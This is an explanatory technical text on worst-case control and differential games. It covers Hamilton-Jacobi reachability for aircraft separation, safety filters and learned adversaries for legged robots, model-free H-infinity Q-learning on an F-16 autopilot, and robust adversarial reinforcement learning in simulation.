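The value of a nonlinear game often has creases, where its gradient does not exist. For example, a swimmer in a canal two units wide who swims at speed 1 to the nearer bank needs time V = 1 − |x|, where x is the signed distance from the centre line. Dynamic programming gives the equation |V′| = 1, which V satisfies everywhere except on the centre line, where both banks are equally near. But any zigzag with slopes of ±1 that is zero at both banks also satisfies the equation except at its corners.

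Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced viscosity solutions in 1983 to pick out the right function. The test compares V with smooth curves that touch it at a crease. For the swimmer's equation, a curve that touches V from above must have a slope of magnitude at most 1, and one that touches it from below must have a slope of magnitude at least 1. The peak on the centre line passes because no smooth curve can touch it from below. A zigzag with a valley fails because a flat line touches the valley from below. The name comes from another way to find the same function, by adding a small smoothing term like the viscosity of a fluid, solving the equation and letting the term shrink to zero.

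### A margin in place of a cost

An integral of squared errors is a poor measure of collision risk, because hours of good separation do not make up for one crash. Safety analysis therefore uses a margin g(x), which is negative when the machine has failed. For two aircraft, g could be the distance between them minus the required separation. The payoff is the smallest margin during the run. The controller now maximises the payoff and the disturbance player minimises it.

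The disturbance also no longer has a price. The player may choose any w from a fixed set W at every moment, so this is a peak bound rather than an energy bound. If f(x, u, w) is the next state in a discrete-time model, the Isaacs equation becomes

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w in W of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

V(x) is the smallest margin the controller can guarantee from x. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which the machine can stay safe against every disturbance in W. The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside W, however brief.

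### Two aircraft

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes the standard example, in which two aircraft en route must stay at least five miles apart. We control one aircraft and treat the other, the intruder, as the disturbance. We assume the intruder makes the most dangerous turns the aircraft can make, even if its pilot isn't hostile.

At a fixed altitude, two positions and two headings make six numbers, but only the intruder's position and heading relative to our aircraft matter. Let x₁ be its distance ahead of us, x₂ its distance to our left and ψ its relative heading. Our speed is v and our turn rate u, and the intruder's are v′ and w. Then

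dx₁/dt = −v + v′ cos ψ + u x₂
dx₂/dt = v′ sin ψ − u x₁
dψ/dt = w − u.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved that the viscosity solution of an Isaacs equation gives the unsafe set for games of this kind. In the signs used here, the equation is

∂V/∂t + min{0, max over u of min over w of ∇V·f} = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x),

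where f stands for the three right-hand sides above. A computer solves it backwards from time zero. The states where V is negative at time −T are those from which the intruder can force a loss of separation within T.

Without the zero inside the equation, V would describe the separation exactly T minutes later, and two aircraft that collided after one minute and then flew apart would count as safe. In lecture slides, Mitchell (2004) obtains the same correction by giving the disturbance player an extra input that, in effect, lets the player stop the motion at the moment of collision. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same approach for a game with four relative states.

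The equation also gives each aircraft's best turn. If p is the gradient of V, our turn rate u is multiplied by p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃, and the intruder's turn rate w by p₃. Each aircraft should therefore turn as hard as it can, left or right depending on the sign of its factor. No term contains both turn rates, so Isaacs' condition holds and it doesn't matter which aircraft chooses its turn first.

When a plant's dynamics mix the control and disturbance inputs, the usual convention favours the disturbance. **Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability** lets the disturbance use non-anticipative strategies, which can depend on the controller's past and present inputs but not its future ones. According to the CMU Intent Lab, this makes the unsafe set slightly larger, so any error overestimates the danger.

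The intruder's reaction can determine whether a turn keeps the two aircraft far enough apart. Suppose both fly at 480 knots, can turn at up to 90 degrees per minute and are approaching head-on. If the intruder holds its course, we can keep five nautical miles of separation by turning as hard as possible once it is 14.9 miles away. If it instead turns towards the same side at the same rate, our turn leaves only 4.7 miles between us. An equally fast intruder directly behind us can never close the gap if we fly straight, so the unsafe set extends much further ahead of the aircraft than behind it.

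### The cost of a grid

To solve the equation numerically, a program stores V on a grid over the state space. With 100 grid points per state variable, the aircraft game, which has three state variables, needs a million values. Five variables would need ten billion values, and six would need a trillion, which would take up about 8 terabytes.

Coarser grids slightly raise the limit on the number of state variables. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) solved a game with five state variables on a grid with roughly 39 points per variable, or about 91 million values, which took 0.7 gigabytes. They put the practical limit at six variables, somewhat above Bernhard's three or four. A model of a walking robot can have 36 variables, which would require 69 billion values even with only two points per variable.

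### Overriding the task policy

A safety filter checks the actions of a task policy, such as one that drives a robot to a goal, and replaces those that could lead to failure. The task policy can then be designed without regard to safety. The simplest filter lets the task policy act while V is above a small threshold and otherwise applies the control that maximises the worst-case value.

For example, suppose a cart moves towards a wall. It can brake or accelerate at 3 m/s², and a disturbance can push it towards the wall at up to 1 m/s². The brakes therefore guarantee a deceleration of 2 m/s². At distance s and speed v towards the wall, the value is

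V = s − v²/4.

At 2 m/s, the filter has to start braking one metre from the wall. Without the disturbance, 0.67 metres would be enough.

With discrete time steps, checking the current value of V can be too late. Suppose the cart is 1.05 metres from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, so V = 0.05. If the task policy accelerates fully for 0.1 seconds and the disturbance pushes the same way, the speed reaches 2.4 m/s and V falls to −0.61. The filter should therefore check the lowest value V could have after the proposed action. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) states the rule this way.

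If V is exact and the cart starts in the safe set, this rule keeps it there forever. The filter allows only actions that keep the cart in the safe set under every admissible disturbance, and there is always at least one such action, the maximising control.

### Learning the value and the opponent

ISAACS replaces the grid with three neural networks trained on simulated runs. A critic estimates the value of each combination of state, control and disturbance, a control policy learns to keep the machine safe, and a disturbance policy learns to make it fail. The critic and the disturbance policy receive more updates than the control policy so that the disturbance can adapt to the current controller. ISAACS also keeps a collection of strong earlier policies and draws opponents from it, which makes the controller less likely to adapt to only one opponent.

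The learners use a discounted version of the Isaacs equation,

V(x) = (1 − β)g(x) + β max over u of min over w of min{ g(x), V(f(x, u, w)) }.

Without the discount, the equation does not determine V, since any constant below the lowest possible margin satisfies it. *MAGICS* (2024), which builds on ISAACS, interprets 1 − β as the probability that the run ends at once. But discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. Suppose the margin is certain to be 1 for a while and −1 from then on. With β = 0.99, the discounted value is still positive if the failure is 69 or more steps away, so a filter based on its sign would treat the state as safe even though failure is certain. The error disappears as β approaches 1.

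Hsu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with five state variables, for which they could also compute the solution on a grid. The critic wrongly classified 1.4 per cent of states as safe and 20.4 per cent as unsafe. The learned controller failed against the worst disturbance from the grid solution when started from 10.4 per cent of the states that an optimal controller could have kept safe.

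If the learned control policy is poor, a filter that simulates it will predict failures that a better controller could avoid, and so intervene too often. If the learned disturbance policy is poor, the filter may predict that a dangerous action is safe. In the car experiment, this happened in 12 per cent of the states where the learned controller fails in the true worst case.

### Checking every disturbance

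Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned controller at run time but not the learned disturbance. Before each action, their filter simulates the car without disturbance, applying the proposed action for one step and the learned safety policy after that. It then computes a linear feedback that steers the car back towards this simulated path, and a set that contains every deviation an admissible disturbance could cause. The filter allows the action if this set never touches an obstacle or the edge of the road and the feedback stays within the steering and acceleration limits.

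The feedback keeps the set small. Without correction, a sideways disturbance of 0.1 m/s can move the car by 0.01 metres in one step of 0.1 seconds and by 0.5 metres in 50 steps. The road extends only 0.6 metres on either side of the centre. If the feedback removed a fifth of the deviation at every step, the total deviation would stay below 0.05 metres.

Hsu and colleagues prove that if the check succeeds over H future steps, the car stays safe for at least H + 1 steps under every disturbance in the set. This holds however bad the learned policy is, because a bad policy only makes the check fail more often. Safety without a time limit also requires the simulated path to end in a region where a known controller can keep the machine forever, such as a stable stance for a robot.

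The theorem requires a bound on the error from replacing the car's equations with linear ones. In the experiment, the filter instead widened the disturbance bound by 5 per cent to allow for this error. The proof covers the experiment only if this margin was large enough, and Hsu and colleagues do not show that it was.

They tested the filters from 395 starting states against the worst disturbance from the grid solution. The full check, with a 50-step horizon, kept the car safe in every run. A filter based on the sign of the critic kept it safe in 94 per cent of runs, and one that simulated the learned disturbance did so in 99 per cent. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.05 also gave 100 per cent, but without a proof and only after manual tuning. The learned controller was already known to survive this disturbance from all the starting states, so these rates are probably higher than they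 would be across the whole safe set.

### Checking one opponent

Finding the set of all deviations takes a lot of computation for complex machines and leads to frequent interventions. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Gameplay Filters* that the ISAACS check overrode the task policy five times as often as the filter based on the grid solution. Their own filter simulates a single run against the learned disturbance. It allows an action if the simulated robot then reaches a stable stance without falling, and otherwise switches to the learned safety policy.

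This is fast enough for four-legged robots with 36 state variables and 12 controls. Nguyen and colleagues trained the policies in simulation against forces of 50 newtons on the robot's torso, then pulled the real robots with a rope while they walked. On the Spirit S40 robot, the new filter withstood 53 of 56 pulls and prevented a fall in 7 of 10 runs. A filter based on the critic prevented a fall in 4 of 10 runs, and the robot fell in every run with the task policy alone. In the runs where the new filter failed, the peak force was at least 52.7 newtons, just above the training limit.

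The filter also prevented falls in all ten runs on irregular ground, which the training had not included, while the other two each did so in five. However, it took 41 seconds on average to reach the goal, compared with 16 for the task policy's successful runs. On the Go2 robot, the filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 pulling runs and the manufacturer's walking controller did so in 7, a difference too small to mean much.

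The simulated tests were harsher. For each finished controller, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary to defeat it, then tested every controller against every adversary. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs without a failure.

| Controller | Adversary trained against the safety policy | Adversary trained against the critic filter | Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | Random disturbances |
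|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Safety policy alone | 37 | 44 | 17 | 88 |
| Critic filter | 37 | 44 | 10 | 86 |
| Gameplay filter | 42 | 45 | 3 | 84 |

Under random disturbances, the three safe controllers perform almost equally well, and all look much better than they are. The adversary trained against the gameplay filter reduces that filter's success rate to 3 per cent, so the disturbance policy inside the filter was far from the worst case. The same adversary reduces the critic filter's success rate to 10 per cent, whereas the adversary trained against the critic filter reduced it only to 44 per cent. As in the experiments with temporally coupled attacks, an adversary trained against a particular controller can miss weaknesses that another adversary finds.

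Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the method should not be relied on alone in a system where a failure would be catastrophic. **MAGICS** proves that a related training method converges if training starts close enough to an equilibrium, where small changes to a policy bring no improvement. The theorem does not rule out a much stronger disturbance elsewhere. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the MAGICS method in a contest between two robots, where the disturbance player represents a real opponent, as in the aircraft game.

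### Barrier functions and smaller corrections

A filter that waits until the last moment has to intervene abruptly, and by then a small error in the learned value can be fatal. A control barrier function limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe set. Let Q(x, u, w) be the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state. In a simple version of the method used by Oh and colleagues, the filter chooses the action closest to the task policy's proposal that satisfies

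min over w of Q(x, u, w) ≥ κV(x),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.9, a cart with V = 0.5 may not lose more than 0.05 in the next step.

Oh and colleagues prove that the exact value function always permits such an action. The best safety action guarantees a Q value of V(x), which is at least κV(x) when V(x) ≥ 0. The next value is then also non-negative, so the same argument applies at the next step. Once the filter has Q and V, it does not need the plant's equations, so it can in principle work with a black-box simulator.

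With neural networks, the proof covers much less. The learned filter uses the output of one disturbance network instead of minimising over all disturbances. If that network is locally optimal, the condition also holds for disturbance policies whose parameters are close to its own, but a very different policy could still do more harm. The result also takes the learned value function as given and does not bound its error.

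The experiments compared the filter with others on a pendulum and a simulated Go2 robot. On the pendulum, the learned safe set was almost as large as the one computed on a grid. Three filters each kept the pendulum safe in all 20 runs against the worst disturbance computed for that filter. One of the three used a barrier function that Oh and colleagues describe as invalid under the pendulum's motor limits, so passing this test does not prove that a barrier function is valid.

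On the Go2 robot, under forces of up to 50 newtons, the new filter prevented failure in all 50 runs, compared with 38 per cent for a last-moment filter and 16 per cent for the task policy. The adversary was the disturbance network that the new filter uses for its predictions, whereas the 3 per cent result for the gameplay filter came from a newly trained adversary. Fifty runs without a failure are also consistent with a true failure rate against this adversary of up to about 6 per cent.

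*Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends barrier functions to tasks that a robot has to complete safely. In simulation, a Go2 robot has to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land and remain upright while a trained disturbance policy applies forces of up to 30 newtons. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it across but left it vulnerable during landing. The new filter also checks that the robot can stay safe afterwards, and it succeeded significantly more often.

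### Computing the opponent instead

Another approach computes the opponent on a grid and learns only the controller. In *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) solve the Isaacs equation for a simplified model and use the gradient of V to find the worst disturbance in each state. They then train a policy against this disturbance with PPO. The disturbance is optimal for the simplified model, and its limits have a physical meaning, but the trained policy has no certificate.

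Hu and colleagues modelled only six of a quadrotor's 12 state variables: the three angles and their rates of change. They solved the resulting game for 21 disturbance limits, from zero to twice the control limit, and used mostly weak disturbances early in training. The table gives the average number of steps before a crash, up to a maximum of 1,000.

| Training method | Computed disturbances | Random disturbances | Constant disturbances |
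|---|---|---|---|
| Computed adversary | 702 | 901 | 677 |
| PPO without an adversary | 287 | 968 | 638 |
| One learned adversary | 253 | 738 | 313 |
| Several learned adversaries | 257 | 802 | 675 |

The computed adversary gave a clear advantage only against the kind of disturbance used in its training. Ordinary PPO did best against random disturbances. The standard deviations were mostly above 400 steps, and each average came from only 30 runs.

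Hu and colleagues also tried a pursuit game with two small wheeled robots. The full value function for its six state variables would have taken up about 120 gigabytes, so they controlled the attacker with a three-variable function that ignored the defender. They started the seven games from positions where, in the model, an optimal defender could always catch the attacker. Their defender caught it in six games, while two defenders trained against learned adversaries caught it in four and five. When a person steered the attacker, the numbers fell to four, two and three, respectively.

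## Learning an aircraft autopilot's H-infinity controller without a model

Linear plants are a good test for learned controllers because the game Riccati equation gives an exact solution to compare them with. Harmon, Baird and Klopf ran an early test of this kind in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (1994), using a linear-quadratic game between a missile and an evading plane. In simulation, their reinforcement learning program converged to the known solution.

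Adaptive dynamic programming is a family of methods that solve such problems from measurements taken while the plant runs. Al-Tamimi (2007) developed four of these methods in a doctoral dissertation, including a form of Q-learning that needs no prior model of the plant. Asma Al-Tamimi, Frank Lewis and Murad Abu-Khalaf published the Q-learning method in *Automatica* the same year, with an F-16 autopilot as the test case.

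### The aircraft and its worst gust

The F-16 model has three state variables: the angle of attack α, the pitch rate q and the elevator angle δ. The control u is the command to the elevator, and the disturbance w acts mainly on the angle of attack. If we leave out the smallest coefficients, the state 0.1 seconds later is

α⁺ = 0.906α + 0.082q + 0.0095w
q⁺ = 0.074α + 0.901q − 0.0096u
δ⁺ = 0.133δ + 0.867u.

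The payoff is the sum over all steps of α² + q² + δ² + u² − γ²w², with γ = 1. For the full model, the game Riccati equation gives the strategies

u = 0.073α + 0.087q − 0.066δ and w = 0.148α + 0.124q.

The learning algorithm should find these numbers. The example is a mild test of worst-case design. The aircraft model is stable, and with the elevator held at zero its gain from w to the state is about 0.38, so it meets the bound of 1 without a controller. If the aircraft starts with an error in α alone, the disturbance player raises the cost by about 3 per cent above that of the LQ regulator.

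### One quadratic function for both players

The algorithm learns a function Q(x, u, w), which is unrelated to the weight matrix Q. It gives the total payoff if the players use u and w for one step from state x and follow their equilibrium strategies afterwards:

Q(x, u, w) = |z|² − γ²|w|² + V(x⁺),

where x⁺ is the next state and V the value of the game. For a linear plant, V is quadratic in the state, so Q is quadratic in x, u and w together, and a single symmetric matrix H holds all its coefficients. The F-16 has three state variables, one control and one disturbance, so H has 15 distinct entries.

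Lewis, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Feedback Control*, sets out the procedure:

1. Run the plant for a while, applying a control and a disturbance, and record x, u, w and x⁺ at every step.
2. For each step, add the measured payoff to the current estimate of Q at the next state, assuming that both players follow their current strategies there.
3. Fit a new H to these sums by least squares.
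4. Set the derivatives of Q with respect to u and w to zero. This gives two linear equations whose coefficients are blocks of H, and their solution is the new pair of strategies.
5. Repeat until H stops changing.

The plant's matrices do not appear in any of these steps.

The boat shows what the repetition does. Suppose its pilot can adjust the engine only once per time unit, so that x⁺ = x + u + w, and let γ = 2. If V = Px², then

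Q = (1 + P)x² + (1 + P)u² + (P − 4)w² + 2P(xu + xw + uw).

Six well-chosen measurements determine the six coefficients. Step 4 then gives u = −Px/(1 + 0.75P), and one round of the procedure replaces P with

1 + P/(1 + 0.75P).

Starting from zero, P takes the values 1, 1.571, 1.721, 1.751 and 1.757 and settles at 1.758, the solution of the game Riccati equation. With exact measurements, the learner reproduces this recursion without being given its equation.

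Each round reduces the boat's error by a factor of about five. The F-16 converges much more slowly because its slowest-decaying motion shrinks by only about 2 per cent per step. Starting from zero, P takes about 120 rounds to come within 1 per cent of the solution. With 15 new measurements per round, the minimum for 15 unknowns, that is 1,800 steps, or three minutes of flight.

In *Adaptive Dynamic Programming (ADP) For Discrete-Time Systems*, Lewis and Vrabie apply the method to frequency control in a power system with four state variables and plot the learned coefficients over 3,000 steps. The learned controller's largest frequency deviation was 19.3 per cent smaller than that of a robust design from 1993. That comparison used one simulated load change, so it does not measure the worst case.

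### Policy iteration as Newton's method

The recursion above is an example of value iteration, which changes the strategies after every small update of the value. Policy iteration first works out the full value of the current strategies and only then changes them. If the boat's players use u = −lx and w = kx, that value is

P = (1 + l² − 4k²) / (1 − (1 − l + k)²).

With l = 0.5 and k = 0, P is 1.667, with an error of 0.09. The strategies derived from this P have a value of 1.759, which reduces the error to 0.0007. After one more round, the error is below 0.0000001.

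The method is fast because it is Newton's method applied to the Riccati equation. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent, solves the simpler equation and repeats. Here the curve is the value after one more step of play, as a function of P. The players' strategies are at a stationary point of the payoff, so changing them slightly has no first-order effect on it. Holding the strategies fixed therefore gives the curve's tangent at the current P, and solving for the value of those strategies is a Newton step.

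Lewis writes this out for a plant without an opponent. In *Minimax Q-learning design for H∞ control of linear discrete-time systems*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2022) base a model-free algorithm on a policy iteration that is Newton's method for the game Riccati equation.

Adding an opponent weakens the convergence proof. With only a controller, policy iteration converges from any stabilising start, and the proof relies on P falling at every round after the first. This argument fails when two players change their strategies together, because one pushes P down and the other up. *Policy Iteration Q-Learning for Data-Based Two-Player Zero-Sum Game* (2021) instead uses Kantorovich's theorem, which guarantees that Newton's method converges if it starts close enough to a solution. Another remedy is to nest the updates, as in a scheme by Abu-Khalaf that Lewis describes. That scheme updates the disturbance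 strategy until it settles against a fixed control, and only then updates the control.

### What convergence requires

Learning fails if both players follow their strategies exactly. In the boat example, u and w would then be fixed multiples of x, so all six products in Q would be multiples of x², and the data would determine only one combination of the six coefficients. The experimenter therefore adds probing noise to both inputs. The noise does not distort the answer, because Q is a function of the inputs actually applied, including the noise. Control theorists call the requirement that the inputs keep varying enough "persistence of excitation".

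Policy iteration also needs an initial controller that stabilises the plant. If the boat's engine is off and there is no current, the boat never returns to its mark, so the payoff is infinite and the formula for P above divides by zero. Value iteration can start from zero, but its early controllers may not stabilise the plant, which would be dangerous in flight.

*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for H2/H∞ Control of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves, for a related problem, that the learned control becomes stabilising after a finite number of rounds. The paper tests the algorithm on the F-16 with random noise that grows with the state. In this problem the controller minimises the output energy without counting the disturbance's penalty, so the two players have different payoffs and the algorithm learns a separate quadratic function for each.

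Finally, γ must be above γ*. For the boat with one engine adjustment per time unit, γ* is √2, because the pilot cannot respond to a current until the next adjustment. A lower γ does not stop the algorithm. With γ = 1.2, value iteration converges to P = 2.38 and gives the rule u = −1.38x. The actual gain of this rule is 2.73, more than twice the specified level.

The failure is visible in the coefficient of w² in the learned function, which is P − γ² = 0.94. Because this is positive, the payoff rises without limit as w grows, and the point found in step 4 is not a maximum. A maximum requires a negative coefficient, and Lewis and Vrabie include the general form of this requirement, γ²I − DᵀPD > 0, among their saddle-point conditions. The learner can check it without a model because the relevant block of H contains DᵀPD − γ²I.

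### Gusts that nobody can order

In step 1 of the procedure, the experimenter applies a disturbance that follows the opponent's current strategy, plus probing noise. This is easy in a simulator, but in a real flight test nobody can make gusts proportional to the angle of attack.

Off-policy methods remove this requirement by separating the strategies that produce the data from the strategies under evaluation. Biao Luo, Huai-Ning Wu and Tingwen Huang introduced such a method for continuous time in *Off-policy reinforcement learning for H∞ control design* (2013). *Model-Free Current Control of Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motors via ESO-Based Disturbance Feedforward* (2026) uses the same idea for electric motors and writes the plant as

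dx/dt = F(x) + Guⁱ + Kwⁱ + G(u − uⁱ) + K(w − wⁱ).

Here uⁱ and wⁱ are the strategies under evaluation in round i, and u and w are the actual inputs. The last two terms account for the difference. The learner follows the value function along the recorded path to get equations for the value of uⁱ and wⁱ, even though neither player used those strategies.

Bahare Kiumarsi, Lewis, Zhong-Ping Jiang and colleagues developed a discrete-time version. *H∞ Optimal Control of Unknown Linear Discrete-Time Systems* lists two advantages over earlier methods: every round can reuse the same data from a fixed policy, and the disturbance does not have to follow a prescribed rule.

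But the difference w − wⁱ is part of the calculation, so the learner still needs the value of w at every step. For an aircraft, this means measuring or estimating the gusts, which must vary enough that the data can separate their effect from the elevator's. The learner also needs the full state. Luo, Wu and Huang's method also requires the matrices that describe how the control and the disturbance enter the plant, but not the plant's own dynamics.

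Even an unmeasured gust that averages zero biases the simple procedure. If the boat meets an additional random current of variance σ², the average value at the next state rises by Pσ². The quadratic function has no constant term to account for this increase, so least squares changes the other coefficients to fit it. Adding a constant to the fit removes this bias, but reducing the remaining random error still requires more data.

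The motor controller handles part of the problem with an observer, a program that estimates the disturbance from the motor's response. The controller cancels the estimated disturbance directly, and the learned H-infinity feedback handles the remainder. Other recent work still assumes that both inputs can be controlled. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (2026) uses nested updates and adds a probing signal to each player's feedback while collecting data.

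### Nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, the value is generally not quadratic, so researchers approximate it with a neural network. Kyriakos Vamvoudakis and Lewis use three networks, for the value, the control and the disturbance, and adjust all three while the plant runs. They prove that the state and the errors in the network weights stay bounded and eventually become small.

The proof assumes that the designer knows the plant's equations, that the value function is smooth, that the networks are large enough to approximate it closely, and that the signals keep exciting the plant. The smoothness assumption excludes games whose value function has abrupt changes in slope, such as the aircraft collision game.

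Bounded learning errors do not give a gain bound. Suppose the learned function V̂ is never negative and satisfies the HJI inequality except for an error of at most ε. The dissipation argument then gives

∫ |z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫ |w|² dt + V̂(x(0)) + εT.

The last term grows with time. With ε = 0.01, the inequality allows ten units of output energy over 1,000 time units even if the plant starts at rest and there is no disturbance. To recover the original bound, the designer has to show that the error shrinks fast enough near the resting state that it does not exceed the output's energy.

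### From noisy data to a certificate

Errors also occur when the plant is linear, because measurements are noisy and every least-squares fit uses finite data. Bo Pang and Jiang proved in 2021 that policy iteration for the LQ regulator still ends up close to the optimal controller if the error in every round is small enough, and that the remaining distance shrinks with the errors. In 2022 Leilei Cui, Tamer Başar and Jiang proved a similar result for a nested policy iteration that solves a linear zero-sum game.

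By these theorems, small errors have small effects, but how small the errors must be depends on the plant. If value iteration makes the same small error in P every round, the errors add up to about 1.2 times that amount for the boat and about 28 times for the F-16. Policy iteration needs fewer rounds, but when the plant settles slowly, evaluating a strategy magnifies errors in the measured payoff in the same way.

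Wu and colleagues drop the separate value estimate and solve equations directly for the strategies. Other researchers apply policy-gradient methods to the same game. Both approaches still require checking the final controller.

In the boat example, a designer who wants a lower bound γ on the worst-case gain needs more accurate data, because a narrower range of feedback gains meets that bound. At γ = 2 the exact feedback gain is 0.758, but any feedback gain between 0.58 and 1.21 keeps the worst-case gain at or below 2. At γ = 1.5 the range narrows to between 0.89 and 1.04, and at the optimal level √2 only a feedback gain of exactly 1 meets the bound.

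Calculating these ranges requires knowledge of the plant, but the learner is supposed to work without a model. Exact measurements solve this problem, because a finite number of them determines every coefficient of H, and the resulting P is the same certificate a model would give. With noisy measurements, many plants are consistent with the data, so the designer must bound the measurement error and show that a single P satisfies the dissipation inequality for all of those plants. If no such P exists at the chosen γ, the designer must collect more data or accept a larger γ.

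## Simulated robots trained against a learned adversary

The learners in the F-16 example had a linear plant, so the value function was quadratic with a known number of coefficients. A walking robot's value function has no such formula, because the robot's feet strike the ground and its motors reach their limits. Researchers usually use a neural network as the controller and train it in simulation with a policy gradient method. Adversarial training adds a second network that pushes the robot.

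### From a priced disturbance to a trained opponent

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya's *Robust reinforcement learning* (2005) uses the H-infinity payoff in a reinforcement learner with three parts: an actor that chooses the control, a "disturber" that chooses the disturbance, and a critic that estimates the value of each state. The payoff penalizes the disturber for larger disturbances. The learner needs no model of the plant.

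*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to deep neural networks. Its method, RARL, treats errors in a simulator as extra forces on the robot. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference is a force at the feet that opposes their motion. An agent that can withstand every such force should also cope with a changed mass or floor, and the designer doesn't have to list every parameter that might be wrong.

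No simulation can try every sequence of forces, so RARL trains an adversary to find harmful ones. Pinto and colleagues describe the aim as raising the average return over the worst few per cent of possible plants, a measure called conditional value at risk. They suggest that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller percentage. The correspondence is only an analogy, because the percentage depends on how likely each plant is and a limit on the adversary's force does not. The adversary can also apply combinations of forces that no single error in mass or friction would produce.

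### Alternating training

At every step, both players observe the full state and act simultaneously. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. As in ATLA, training alternates between updating the agent with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the agent fixed. Each update uses new simulated runs.

Both players learn with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that, like PPO, limits how far each update changes the policy. Each policy is a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Pinto and colleagues trained for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks, all in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They chose by hand where the adversary could push, so that its forces would reach the robot's weak points.

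For each task, they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, starting from different random seeds. The table gives the average return of the best policy from each group when tested without an adversary.

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
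| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the robot | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |

The best RARL policy scored 7 per cent higher on HalfCheetah and 8 per cent higher on Walker2d, but slightly lower on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four, and its results on Hopper also varied much less between seeds. RARL therefore seems to have helped more by preventing poor runs than by improving the best ones. Both methods trained for the same number of iterations, but the adversary's updates need their own simulated runs, so RARL may have used more simulation in total.

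These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues uses 12,135 as the score of an expert policy on a newer version of HalfCheetah.

### Tests with changed mass and friction

Pinto and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. RARL policies kept more of their reward than the others, which is to be expected because they had already trained against similar adversaries.

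The tests with changed physics are more informative, because the adversary had never altered a mass or a friction coefficient. One test changed the mass of the pendulum or of the robot's torso, and another changed the friction for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. When the friction differed from its training value, returns fell sharply for the ordinary policies and less for the RARL policies. RARL also did better for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two robots tested with both changes at once.

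The forces the adversary learned to apply suggest why some of this robustness carries over. When Hopper's foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the load on the foot. The foot then has less grip, as it would on a slippery floor. On the pendulum task, if the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of motion. The cart then has to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and may run out of track.

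### When a model error is a bounded force

Newton's law shows how far the idea behind RARL holds. Suppose that the simulator gives a part the mass m, but its true mass is m + Δ. If F is the total of the other forces on the part and a is its acceleration, then (m + Δ)a = F, which we can rewrite as

ma = F − Δa.

The error is therefore exactly equivalent to an extra force −Δa, and gravity adds the extra weight Δg. But the force −Δa grows with the robot's acceleration, whereas the adversary's force has a fixed limit.

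In Chen and colleagues' version of RARL, the adversary can push only Hopper's foot, with a force of up to 5 newtons. The torso in the 2017 tests has a mass of 3.53 kg, and an extra 0.51 kg (14 per cent) weighs 5 newtons when the robot stands still. The equivalent force is larger when it lands from a hop. The extra weight also acts on the torso, where the adversary cannot push. In the H-infinity game, the matrix D that determines where disturbances enter would have to include both the foot and the torso.

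Friction has a similar problem. If a foot slides under a load N, an error of Δμ in the friction coefficient changes the force on it by ΔμN. The weight of Hopper's torso alone loads the foot with 35 newtons, so an error of 0.2 changes the force by 6.9 newtons. While the foot grips the floor, the same error may have no effect. Friction on a sliding foot always opposes the slide, but the adversary can push in either direction. The agent therefore prepares for some forces that no friction error would cause, and may not encounter others that one would cause.

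For such errors, the small-gain theorem instead allows the equivalent force to grow with the robot's motion, as long as the gain of the error stays below 1/γ. RARL provides no such limit. Its results with changed mass and friction are evidence of robustness over the ranges tested, but the training method does not guarantee that robustness.

### What RARL leaves out of the H-infinity game

RARL keeps the two players and their opposed rewards but drops the penalty on disturbance energy, so the adversary can use its full force at every step, as in the peak-bounded problems for the oscillator. The rewards are not quadratic and contact with the ground makes the dynamics nonlinear, so no Riccati equation gives the value of the game or the players' best strategies.

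Training therefore produces whatever pair of policies it has reached when it stops, instead of a computed saddle point. These policies are evaluated by test scores and have no certificate of robustness.

Pinto and colleagues assume that the underlying game has a saddle point. They cite earlier work on Markov games to argue that min and max can be exchanged, so the game's upper and lower values are equal.

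*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this equality only for games with finitely many states and actions, whereas the robots have continuous ones. The result also allows any randomised policy, but a network of fixed size can represent only some of them. Even if the equality holds, training may not find the saddle point, because the return is generally not concave in the agent's weights or convex in the adversary's. Other researchers have shown that RARL can be unstable even on linear plants with quadratic costs.

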